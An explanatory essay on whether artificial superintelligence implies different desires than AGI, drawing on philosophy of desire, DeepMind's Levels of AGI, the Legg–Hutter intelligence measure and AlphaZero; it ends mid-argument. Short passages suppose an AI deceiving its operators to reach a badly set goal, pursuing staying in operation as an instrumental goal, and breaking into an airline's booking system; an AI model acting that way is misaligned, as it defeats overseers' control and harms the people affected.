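# Does "artificial superintelligence" imply a different kind of agency and desires than artificial general intelligence?

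## The claim, and what agency and desire can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks; definitions differ on whether it must also work without supervision. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that outperforms all humans across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Under these definitions, the two terms refer to levels of ability.

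Popular accounts often add that an ASI would want things, whereas an AGI would be a very good tool that carries out instructions. IBM's *Understanding the different types of artificial intelligence* describes AGI by the tasks it could learn and perform, but says that "Super AI" would "feel emotions, have needs and possess beliefs and desires of their own". BGR's *What Is AI Superintelligence?* cites experts for the view that an ASI would make its own decisions. In *What Is Artificial Superintelligence (ASI)?*, Lyons-Cunha writes that a sentient machine, meaning one with the capacity to feel, might develop its own desires and motivations, but that a superintelligent machine would not necessarily be sentient. On her account, then, the desires come from sentience, and high intelligence alone does not guarantee them.

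If the claim is right, questions about what an AI system wants can wait until machines surpass people. Otherwise, those questions arise earlier or depend on something other than ability.

### Four properties behind the word "wants"

The claim conflates at least four properties: delegated autonomy, goal-directedness, desire and self-given goals. A travel-booking assistant, for example, can acquire them one at a time.

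In its simplest form, the assistant only answers questions. A user asks for flights to Lisbon on Friday, reads the list and buys the ticket herself. The assistant may be better at finding fares than any human travel agent, but it still has none of the four properties.

Now the user gives the assistant her card details and lets it complete the purchase without her approving each screen. The assistant has delegated autonomy, which means it acts without step-by-step supervision on a goal that someone else has set. The program behind it may be a fixed script that stops and displays an error if the airline's website is down.

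A better version responds to the dead website by trying another airline, then an airport an hour away, then a night train. It shows goal-directedness, the degree to which a system works towards an outcome and finds new ways to reach it when something blocks the old ones. A system can have autonomy with hardly any goal-directedness, as the fixed script did. It can also have a good deal of goal-directedness and little autonomy, like an assistant that searches inventively but waits for permission before every purchase.

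So far the rerouting could come from a list of fallbacks that a programmer wrote in advance. Suppose the programmer replaces the list with a stored target, "the traveller is in Lisbon by nine on Friday", and a procedure that picks whichever action is most likely, given the assistant's information, to make the target true. When news of a strike arrives two days after the booking, the assistant rebooks without being asked. The stored target now functions as a desire, which is a state that, together with beliefs, moves a system to bring something about. This desire operates in the assistant even though the user supplied it.

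In the last change, after a year of bookings, the assistant starts steering the traveller towards low-emission trips, even though they are somewhat more expensive and less punctual. Nobody gave it this aim, and the aim serves none of its other goals. If the assistant adopted it by revising what it pursues, the aim is a self-given goal. But training could also have produced it by accident, if the developers rewarded high customer ratings and low-emission trips happened to earn them. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes the objective for which designers select a system from the goals the system comes to have. The two can differ without the system having chosen anything. The psychiatrist Ralph Lewis, whom Lyons-Cunha quotes, also distinguishes self-given goals from accidental ones. He expects a sentient AI to form goals beyond both those that people programmed and those that emerged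 from how they made it.

The assistant never had to improve at anything outside travel, and no version of it can draft a contract or diagnose an illness. The example shows only that the properties are separable in principle. We would need evidence to know whether greater ability tends to produce them in practice.

### Beliefs, desires and the prediction of behaviour

Some philosophers hold that a desire is fundamentally a disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes alongside competing views. The dispute over AGI and ASI is about what causes behaviour, so it doesn't need to address felt desire.

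Philosophers usually explain behaviour with the belief-desire model, which explains an action by a belief and a desire together. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, a philosophical paper on machine agency, compares beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. A better map makes a destination easier to reach, but it doesn't supply one. Beliefs and desires also differ in what should change when they don't match the world. If the assistant's records show a booking that doesn't exist, the records need correcting, but if its target is a booking that doesn't exist, the assistant has to make one.

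On this model, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the action-based theory as the most widely held theory of desire, and explains that without the reference to belief, a woman with a stutter would count as desiring to stutter because she is disposed to do so. The same test is useful for machines. If a bug makes the assistant always select aisle seats, that does not amount to a desire for them. The assistant would have such a desire if it also did other things that, according to its information, were likely to get it an aisle seat, such as checking in early or paying a supplement.

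The definition still has counterexamples. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault, and whose nerves then dispose him to serve that way. He has the belief and the disposition, but he does not want to double-fault. Some philosophers reply that a desire must have the function of producing action, which a belief about double faults lacks. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, likewise describes an account on which a state is a desire because of the role it plays alongside belief, whatever feeling comes with it.

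Desires also generate further desires. An assistant that aims to get its user to Lisbon by nine will, given the right information, also aim to book a seat on a particular flight and get the payment through. These are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues because they serve another goal. It pursues a final goal for its own sake. One way to find a person's final goals is to keep asking why they want something. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, observes that the questions usually stop once the person names comfort or survival, since nobody needs a further reason to want them.

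People can easily mistake an AI's instrumental goals for signs of independence. If an assistant that books flights opens a frequent-flyer account without being told to, an onlooker may conclude that it has begun to want things for itself, even though the account is only a way to get cheaper seats. Much of the debate about advanced AI depends on this distinction between instrumental and final goals. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain instrumental goals, such as staying in operation, serve a wide range of final goals.

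The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed determining which desires a machine has, if any, by looking at what one has to assume in order to predict its behavior. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses the example of a person playing chess against a computer. The player could predict the computer's next move from the physical stance, by tracing its physical state through to its output, or from the design stance, by working through its program. The best chess computers of the time were already too complex for either method to be practical. The player could still use the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine has information about the board and goals such as checkmate, then working out the most rational move. The prediction is the same whether the goals are called "desires" or "goal-specifications", and whether or not the machine is conscious.

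In the 1971 paper, Dennett left open whether such systems really have beliefs and desires. Ten years later, he argued that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if the strategy reliably predicts a great deal of its behaviour, and that whether the strategy succeeds is an objective fact.

Predictive success alone would be too loose a test for desire, because a lectern always behaves as if it desired to stay where it is. Dennett excludes the lectern because attributing that desire to it adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew it would stay put. A thermostat is a borderline case. If it has only a sensor and a switch, its internal states could just as well regulate the water in a tank. As it gains an eye that recognises shivering occupants, some geographical information, and the ability to choose and buy fuel, it fits fewer other jobs, until one can reasonably say that it has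 beliefs about heat and about the room it heats.

Ngo raises a different objection, that the intentional stance helps only someone who already has some idea of a system's likely goals. People know this about each other and about familiar artefacts, but they know much less about a neural network with a trillion parameters.

If a desire is only a state that helps to predict behaviour, as the stance allows, then a chess computer of 1971 had desires, decades before anyone could call a machine generally intelligent. A defender of the popular claim must therefore mean something more demanding by "desire".

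### Goal-directedness by degrees

Ngo breaks goal-directedness into six abilities that a system can have to varying degrees, so we can describe how much more goal-directed one system is than another. The travel assistant illustrates what lacking each ability would look like.

| Ability | What it involves | A travel assistant that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | Models fares and timetables, but leaves its own bookings out of the model |
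| Planning | Considering a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones | Looks no further than the next purchase |
| Consequentialism | Judging plans by the value of their outcomes | Applies its booking rules whatever the result |
| Scale | Letting effects over large distances and long periods influence its choice | Ignores everything after the plane lands |
| Coherence | Working as a unit towards the plan it judges best | Books the flight to one city and the hotel in another |
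| Flexibility | Adapting its plans when circumstances change | Keeps to an itinerary after the airline cancels a connection |

Self-awareness here means that a system's model of the world includes the system itself; it does not require consciousness. Ngo presents the list as a starting point, without claiming it is complete. The list makes clear why "is it an agent?" rarely has a yes-or-no answer. A calculator probably has none of the six abilities. A navigation system that reroutes drivers around traffic is consequentialist to a limited extent and has little of the other five. A question-answering system could lack planning or consequentialism and still be extremely capable. Ngo can imagine that language models trained only to answer questions could learn to answer ones no human can, yet have none of the six abilities.

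He thinks more intelligent systems should acquire these traits more easily, but he argues that the traits will not appear unless training selects for them. Human intuition misleads us here, he says, because evolution shaped our understanding of the world together with our drive to change it. He acknowledges, however, that training in open-ended environments rewards systems that plan far ahead, and that developers have commercial reasons to prefer systems that can work out for themselves how to reach a goal. Capability and agency might then increase together because developers pursue both, without either causing the other.

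A high score on all six abilities does not show what goal a system pursues or where that goal came from. An AI with all six might have the goal of remaining subordinate to people, and so might never seek power over them.

### Four readings of the claim

With these distinctions in hand, "AGI follows instructions and ASI wants things" can mean four different things, and each calls for different evidence.

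On the definitional reading, the claim is that having desires is part of the meaning of "ASI" but not of "AGI". The relevant evidence is how writers use the terms, and they disagree. Techopedia's *What is Artificial Superintelligence?* includes "autonomous, self-aware" in its definition of ASI. TechTarget's *What is artificial superintelligence (ASI)?* defines it by intellectual powers alone, as does another IBM page, which distinguishes ASI from "strong AI", IBM's term for consciousness or a true mind. Other sources attribute independent goals to AGI. *From Narrow to General to Super Intelligence*, published by the electronics distributor Mouser, describes machines as setting their own goals once they reach human-level intelligence, and *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* refers to the "endogenous goals" of AGI itself. Anyone can stipulate that an ASI must have desires,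 but this would predict nothing, since a machine that outperformed everybody and had no desires would just need a different name.

The threshold reading is the prediction that desires first appear at superhuman capability. It would gain support if systems up to human level showed no desires under tests able to detect them, and systems trained in the same way began to show them after passing that level. A clear case of desire in a less capable system would count against it, as would a superhuman system without any. These tests must use the same sense of "desire" throughout, because the reading is already false in the thin sense that fits a chess computer but remains open if desires must be goals a system gives itself. A machine that beats all humans at one game is not an ASI, so its lack of wider desires shows that skill alone does not produce them, but not whether superhuman ability across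 many domains would. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* examines and rejects a closely related claim, that a specialised machine turns into a general agent as a by-product of improving itself.

On the tendency reading, systems become more goal-directed by degrees as their capability rises, perhaps with no point at which wanting begins. The best evidence for this would be goal-directedness that rises with capability across models trained by the same method. The reading would be weakened if goal-directedness stayed flat or fell, or if the rise disappeared once researchers compared only models with the same amount of training to work independently. A simple correlation proves little, since a developer may give its most capable models the most training of this kind.

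Finally, on the stakes reading, the goals may stay the same while their consequences grow. An assistant that is set on finding the cheapest fare, but can only search, makes its user's trip somewhat less comfortable. If it can also break into the airline's booking system, pursuing the same goal can do far more damage. The website Keep the Future Human describes a loyal AGI whose creator is a potted fern that can answer one question a week. The AGI stays loyal, but the fern loses meaningful control because it is so slow that the AGI makes most of the decisions. Systems of different ability that pursue the same goal with effects of different size would be evidence for the stakes reading. The reading would be incomplete if the goals themselves changed as capability rose, and it would fail for systems whose limited access kept their effects small however able they became. It is compatible with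 the tendency reading and can hold even if no threshold exists.

For each of the eight cases that follow, we therefore ask (1) how capable the system is, and over how many kinds of task, and (2) in which sense, if any, it has goals. We need separate answers to both before we can ask whether the capability explains the goals.

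## DeepMind's Levels of AGI: capability and autonomy on separate scales

Levels of AGI puts AGI and ASI on one scale and autonomy on another. This makes it a good scheme for testing the definitional reading, on which desires are part of the meaning of "ASI" but not of "AGI". Researchers at Google DeepMind published the paper in 2023 and presented it the next year at ICML, a large machine-learning conference.

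### Performance and generality

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme, which rates AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples below date from September 2023, when the researchers thought no public system had passed the first general level.

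| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a simple rule-based program | Emerging AGI, such as the ChatGPT of 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Competent AGI |
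| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | Expert AGI |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | ASI |

Morris and colleagues define ASI as a general system with superhuman performance. AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, outperforms every human but only at a few games, so they classify it as superhuman narrow AI. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence, gets the same rating. An ASI would reach that standard on a wide range of tasks. It might also do things that people cannot, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. The definition does not cover what the system wants.

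The levels overlap more than the table suggests. A system's rating is the minimum performance it reaches on most tasks, so a Competent AGI can be superhuman at some tasks. In *From AGI to ASI*, a later DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already are. Anyone who predicts that AI will develop desires at "superhuman capability" therefore has to specify how many tasks it must be superhuman at, and which ones.

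Morris and colleagues based the scheme on six principles, which they drew from a comparison of nine existing definitions of AGI. The most relevant principle here is that a definition should focus on "capabilities, not processes", so it should describe what a system can accomplish and leave open how. An AGI therefore doesn't have to think or understand as people do, be conscious, or have feelings. The argument is mostly practical. Whether a machine can think seems to be a separate question from what it can do, and its capabilities are much easier to measure. Researchers also have no agreed test for consciousness, so a definition that required it would be unusable.

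Morris and colleagues do not name desire among the qualities they exclude. But if a desire is a state that works together with beliefs to produce action, it is part of the process by which a system gets its results, so the principle excludes it too. Two systems with the same scores would get the same rating even if only one had desires. The scheme is therefore a clear counterexample to the definitional reading, although it does not settle whether the systems that reach the ASI cell will have desires. Morris and colleagues add that interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of AI models, may one day make it possible to measure processes as well.

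Capability and autonomy aren't completely separate, because some tasks seem to need goal-directedness. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a test in which an AI is given a $100,000 investment and several months to turn it into $1,000,000. To pass, a system would have to plan well ahead and find another way to make money if a supplier let it down. Morris and colleagues think his test best matches Competent AGI. If general ability includes tasks like this one, it requires a good deal of goal-directedness three levels below ASI, though in pursuit of a goal the investor set.

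### Six levels of autonomy

In their second table, Morris and colleagues describe ways for people and an AI system to divide work. "Likely" in the last column means that they expect people to be able to deploy and adopt that arrangement successfully once systems reach the capability level given there.

| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example | Likely from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | Sketching with a pencil | Not applicable |
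| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it | Using a search engine | Competent narrow AI |
| 2: Consultant | The AI has a substantial role, but only when someone calls on it | Having a language model summarise documents | Expert narrow AI; Emerging AGI |
| 3: Collaborator | Person and AI work as equals and coordinate goals and tasks | Training against a chess program | Expert narrow AI; Competent AGI |
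| 4: Expert | The AI leads; a person gives feedback or does subtasks | Using AI to advance scientific discovery | Expert AGI |
| 5: Agent | The AI is fully autonomous | Autonomous personal assistants | Exceptional AGI; ASI |

A reader could easily conclude from this table that systems acquire purposes of their own somewhere near the bottom, as the popular claim suggests. The table starts with tools and ends with agents, and ASI appears only in the last row. The risks that Morris and colleagues list also change. For tools, these include people losing skills and the disruption of established industries. For agents, they include concentration of power and misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what people intended. Morris and colleagues also expect many of the most extreme risks to emerge at the Exceptional and ASI levels, where an AI that outperforms its operators might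 deceive them.

But the table is about how much people delegate to AI. Morris and colleagues write that greater capability leaves higher levels of autonomy "unlocked, but not determined". For example, a car that can drive itself anywhere would count as Exceptional or Superhuman narrow AI, but a driving instructor might still want a car with no automation for a learner, as might someone who enjoys driving. Similarly, the user of the travel-booking assistant could raise its autonomy from consultant to agent without changing the program.

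The last row also counts against the popular claim in two ways. First, it lists Exceptional AGI alongside ASI, and an Exceptional AGI performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults, which is below the superhuman level. So even if the row did describe AI developing desires, this would happen before ASI. Second, Morris and colleagues explicitly assume that a fully autonomous AI can act in an aligned way without continuous oversight and knows when to consult people. A very capable system that pursued its own aims against its users' wishes would therefore not be ready for the highest level of autonomy.

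The deception example doesn't involve a goal the AI gave itself either. Morris and colleagues imagine an AI that deceives its operators to achieve a "mis-specified goal", meaning one that people set badly. A weaker system with the same goal could be unable to fool anyone. This fits the stakes reading, on which greater capability makes the same goal more dangerous.

Morris and colleagues acknowledge that capability and autonomy tend to rise together. Genewein and colleagues suggest one reason: human feedback is slow and expensive, so developers are under pressure to do without it. They argue that agents which receive fewer corrections rely more on internal objectives, which raises the risk that they will pursue instrumental goals in ways nobody intended. If they are right, the immediate cause is the lack of supervision, so a moderately capable system could show the same effect if left alone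 for long enough. Genewein and colleagues offer no measurements to support this argument.

### Other definitions of AGI and ASI

DeepMind's scheme alone isn't enough to show how people use "AGI" and "ASI". But if the definitional reading were right, we would expect most definitions to attribute autonomy or desire to ASI rather than AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead makes autonomy part of AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues think this definition corresponds to Exceptional AGI. The autonomy it describes is delegated, since economically valuable work is work that someone wants done.

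*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also builds autonomy into its levels, including those below AGI. The scale starts with fixed automation, which follows a script and fails when conditions change slightly. It places "Self-Improving AI" two steps below "Full AGI", although popular accounts often reserve self-improvement for superintelligence.

Most other definitions of AGI mention neither autonomy nor desires. In a 1997 article about military technology, Mark Gubrud used the term for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel later popularised the term for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Murray Shanahan emphasised the ability to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by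 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. DeepMind's follow-up to its levels, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of the important aspects of human cognition that an AGI should match.

Researchers who define superintelligence also usually do so by ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the term widely known, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Morris and colleagues require only that an ASI outperform individuals, but Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and to be about ten times faster. Their definition doesn't specify the system's goals, and they go on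 to ask what those might be.

"Ultimate AGI", the top level in *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024), sounds much more independent. Such a system would learn, reason and make decisions far beyond human capacity, and would develop itself without any human intervention. But it would do all this "given a certain goal, possibly vague and high-level", so its goal would still come from people. They might have little idea how it would interpret a vague instruction, and much could go wrong in the interpretation.

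Wikipedia comes closer to the popular claim, since it introduces a superintelligence as a "hypothetical agent" and AGI as a type of artificial intelligence. This difference in wording carries little weight, because in AI research an agent is usually anything that receives information and acts on it, which can include a thermostat. The explainers that do describe ASI as having its own desires or making its own decisions, such as IBM's page on "Super AI", are mostly for a general audience. Someone who learned the terms from them could reasonably think the distinction was standard.

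Companies and governments have since used "superintelligence" in other senses. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg described Meta's aim as "personal superintelligence" that would help people achieve their own goals. That November, Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, announced work on a "humanist superintelligence" with limits on its autonomy. Both men described something that serves its users, which is AGI's role in the popular claim.

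The United States government went further on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). He said that the new term better reflected what the technology could do, and IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes him as saying that "the word super is the best word of all". Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* reports that the order binds only the executive branch and doesn't change the legal definition of AI. The president's science and technology adviser has 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of the new term. For now, an agency that writes about an ordinary chatbot has to call it super intelligence. Used this way, the term doesn't imply that a system outperforms people or that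 it wants anything.

### A formula for intelligence

Genewein and colleagues base their account of AGI and ASI loosely on a mathematical measure of intelligence from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, Legg and Hutter define intelligence as how well an agent can achieve goals across many different environments. Goals are part of this definition at every level of intelligence, so it seems to leave no room for an AGI without them.

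Legg and Hutter include goals because they want intelligence to be observable. They allow that an agent without an objective might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but its intelligence would be invisible and have no practical consequence. They also need a way to give the agent its goal. Building the goal in would restrict each agent to a single goal, and explaining it would require the agent to understand language, so they use rewards, as animal trainers do. At each turn the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action.

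They illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The player is the agent, the coins and the payout are the environment, and a correct guess earns a reward of 1. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, and one that always guesses two is right a quarter of the time. If the coins were biased, a better agent would keep track of the results and change its guess.

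Universal intelligence is an agent's performance over all such games, with more weight on the simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), with the sum taken over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, in the form of a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule that produces the observations and rewards.
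- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

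The limit on total reward solves a problem about time. Discounting later rewards by a fixed percentage at each step is an alternative, but it would give the agent little reason to look past a certain point. With a 5% discount per step, the agent would plan only about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need longer plans.

To see how the weights work, suppose there are only two environments. The simpler one takes 3 bits to describe and the other takes 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that expects a reward of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second scores 0.9/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.119. An agent that expects 0.5 and 0.8 scores about 0.088, even though its rewards add up to more. The real measure computes the same kind of weighted sum over infinitely many environments.

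Under this formula, a weak agent and a superintelligent one face the same goals and differ only in how much reward they collect. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent of Hutter's that no computer could run. Genewein and colleagues treat AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence, far above any ASI, and AIXI maximises a reward it did not choose. Setting its own goals would give an agent no advantage on this measure. A player who cared more about the pattern on the coins than about guessing correctly would lose points, unless studying the pattern improved her guesses.

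We also can't infer from a high score that an agent desires the reward. Legg and Hutter don't restrict how the agent works inside, so a program that prints the digits of a number can count as an agent, and so can a person pressing buttons. The rule "always guess one head" is the best strategy for fair coins, yet it contains no representation of winning. The goals are part of the test, so the score doesn't show whether the agent also has goals, in the sense of internal states that guide its behaviour.

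Genewein and colleagues use the measure to argue that intelligence is a continuum, so they see no need for a precise boundary between AGI and ASI. This removes one reason to expect a sudden difference, but the threshold reading could still be right. Desires could appear at some point on a continuous scale, just as water heats continuously but boils at a particular temperature. We would need evidence from actual systems to find out.

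The measure has well-known weaknesses. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, explain that it is only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses, to justify their weights. Genewein and colleagues mention the objection that an average over all computable worlds may be irrelevant to AI in our own. These are good reasons to distrust any particular ranking of agents, but they don't change where the goals come from, because the reward would still come from outside under other weights.

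### Open-endedness as a condition of superintelligence

The best argument for including a difference in kind in the definition of ASI comes from another DeepMind group. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) accepts the definition of ASI that Morris and colleagues gave, but argues that any system that meets it must also be open-ended. An open-ended system keeps producing artifacts, which can be designs, proofs, strategies or anything else, that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from.

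Both conditions depend on how well the observer can predict what comes next. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts.

- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is an even later T′ for which the expected error ℓ(t, T′) is greater than ℓ(t, T). An observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict further on.
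- Learnability: for every T, if t′ is greater than t and both come before T, the expected error ℓ(t′, T) is smaller than ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the past makes any given artifact easier to predict.

A television that shows random static fails on novelty, because once a viewer learns that the picture is random, there is nothing left to learn. If it keeps switching to random channels, it fails on learnability, because the viewer can't use earlier channels to predict the next one. Novelty and learnability also depend on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering could find the designs new and instructive, but a mouse could not understand them, and an alien with far greater knowledge would find nothing new in them.

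Hughes and colleagues make this a condition of ASI because people and societies accumulate knowledge and technology by continuing to invent, with no fixed end. An ASI can by definition do a wide range of tasks better than any human, so it must also be able to keep inventing. The researchers doubt that a model could acquire this ability just by training on a fixed collection of human data, because people seldom record the whole process of discovery. They expect that a system would instead have to propose ideas, test them against evidence and learn from the results, much as scientists do.

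Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a system can be open-ended without choosing its own goals. The two conditions concern a system's output and an observer's predictions, not why the system produces that output. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo as open-ended because during training it kept finding strategies that surprised human experts and that they could learn from, though its goal throughout was the one its developers chose, to win at Go. They also count biological evolution, which has no goals.

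"Levels of AGI" discusses agents that set their own goals, but only as one possible route. Its early example is Voyager, a program that plays the video game Minecraft and uses a language model to draw up its own curriculum of tasks. Voyager chooses what to attempt next, which is more independent than anything the travel assistant did when it looked for another flight. Still, its developers built in the larger purpose that the tasks serve, which is to explore the game and acquire skills. To give itself a final goal, the system would have to change the standard by which it picks its tasks, and open-endedness doesn't require that.

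Open-endedness also doesn't separate ASI from AGI. If open-ended invention is how humans make discoveries, a machine that matched human researchers would need it as much as one that surpassed them. AlphaGo was open-ended without being general. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system would no longer be open-ended to human observers if its creations became too complex for people to understand, which could happen as an ASI became more capable.

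Their discussion of control gives the popular claim more support. Open-ended systems often lack a well-defined objective that a designer could adjust, and they become less predictable by design. If developers can build ASI only in this way, superintelligent systems may well choose more of their own tasks than earlier systems did, and developers may know less about what those systems are pursuing. That would be evidence for the tendency reading, but it depends on a prediction about engineering, and Hughes and colleagues describe their own routes to open-ended systems as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive.

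Two years later, Genewein and colleagues did not include open-endedness in their definition of ASI, and they left unresolved whether scaling up open-ended search would be enough to reach it. They suggested that "transformative creativity", the creation of entirely new ways of thinking, may be a hallmark of ASI. They cited DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who proposed testing whether an AI with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. This is similar to novelty, and is also a standard for what a system produces.

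Recent results in mathematics suggest that machines can make new discoveries without starting from aims of their own. The achievements that Genewein and colleagues list include a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, and a proposed proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computers. Human mathematicians had posed both problems. Even curiosity could come from a designer. Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical "knowledge-seeking" agent that is rewarded for reducing its own uncertainty. It would explore without being given a task, because its designers had made learning its final goal.

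## AlphaZero: superhuman skill and the source of desires

DeepMind's AlphaZero plays chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go better than any human. Because its developers published how it works, we can see where its goal came from and check whether the goal changed as the program improved.

### How AlphaZero learned to play

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018) describes AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search procedure and learns by playing against itself. It starts with the rules of a game but no human games to learn from and no advice about strategy. Each game has its own separately trained copy, so the copy that plays chess can't play Go.

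1. The network receives a position and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move. The other is a value, v, which estimates how the game will end, on a scale from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to +1 (a win).
2. Before each move, the program simulates many continuations from the current position, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At each step of a simulation it picks a move that it has seldom explored, that the network rates as probable and that has led to positions with high values.
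3. The program then chooses its actual move according to how often the search visited each option.
4. When the game ends, the rules give the outcome, z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
5. Training adjusts the network to bring its values closer to the real outcomes and its move probabilities closer to the results of the search. The next game uses the updated network.

The adjustment in step 5 reduces a quantity called the loss:

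l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value estimate. If the network gave a position a value of 0.3 and the player went on to lose, the squared error is (−1 − 0.3)², or 1.69. If the game had ended in a draw, it would be 0.09.

The second term compares the network's move probabilities, p, with the share of visits that each move received in the search, π. If there are two possible moves, and the network gives the first a probability of 10% but the search spends 80% of its visits on it, the term is about 1.86. It would fall to 0.50 if the network matched the search. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The network improves by imitating the search, and a better network makes the next search more accurate. The last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large.

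AlphaZero's first games consisted of random moves. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, after four hours of training. Silver and colleagues then tested the fully trained copies against leading programs, which already played above human level.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 9 hours | Stockfish, computer chess champion of 2016 | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses |
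| Shogi | About 12 hours | Elmo, computer shogi champion of 2017 | Won 91.2% of games |
| Go | About 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's previous Go program | Won 61% of games |

Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish. AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

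### What AlphaZero's goal leaves out

AlphaZero's goal is to maximise the expected outcome of the game, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Its designers chose that goal, and a slightly different one would have produced different play. For example, one move might win 60% of the time and lose 40%, while another wins 40% of the time and otherwise draws. A program that maximised the probability of winning, as AlphaGo Zero did, would choose the first move. AlphaZero would choose the second, because its expected outcome is 0.4 rather than 0.2. Silver and colleagues made the change because chess and shogi can end in draws.

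If a desire is defined as a state that works with beliefs to produce action, AlphaZero has a desire to win. It makes the moves that it estimates are likely to improve the outcome. It is highly goal-directed within the game. It will sacrifice a piece for an advantage much later, and it finds another plan when its opponent blocks the first.

AlphaZero's goal refers only to the board. In its search, the opponent is just a source of moves, which AlphaZero predicts with the same network it uses for its own moves. It can't represent the opponent as a person who might be tired or easy to distract, and it doesn't represent its own hardware. An engineer who cut the power while AlphaZero was winning would end its chance to win, but no branch of its search tree corresponds to a power cut, so it would have no reason to prevent one.

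During training, AlphaZero went from playing random moves to beating a champion program, while its goal stayed the same. This counts against the idea that skill by itself generates new desires. But the design hardly allowed any other result, because a network that outputs only moves and an estimate of the game's outcome could not have developed an interest in anything but the game.

### Can a specialised program become a general agent?

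Karim Jebari and Joakim Lundborg argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that no amount of self-improvement would give AlphaZero wider desires. They are responding to a scenario they attribute to Nick Bostrom, in which a specialised AI gets better at processing information and becomes a general agent as a by-product. They call an agent general if it can act in diverse situations, as a dog can, and they consider a thermostat very specialised.

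Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

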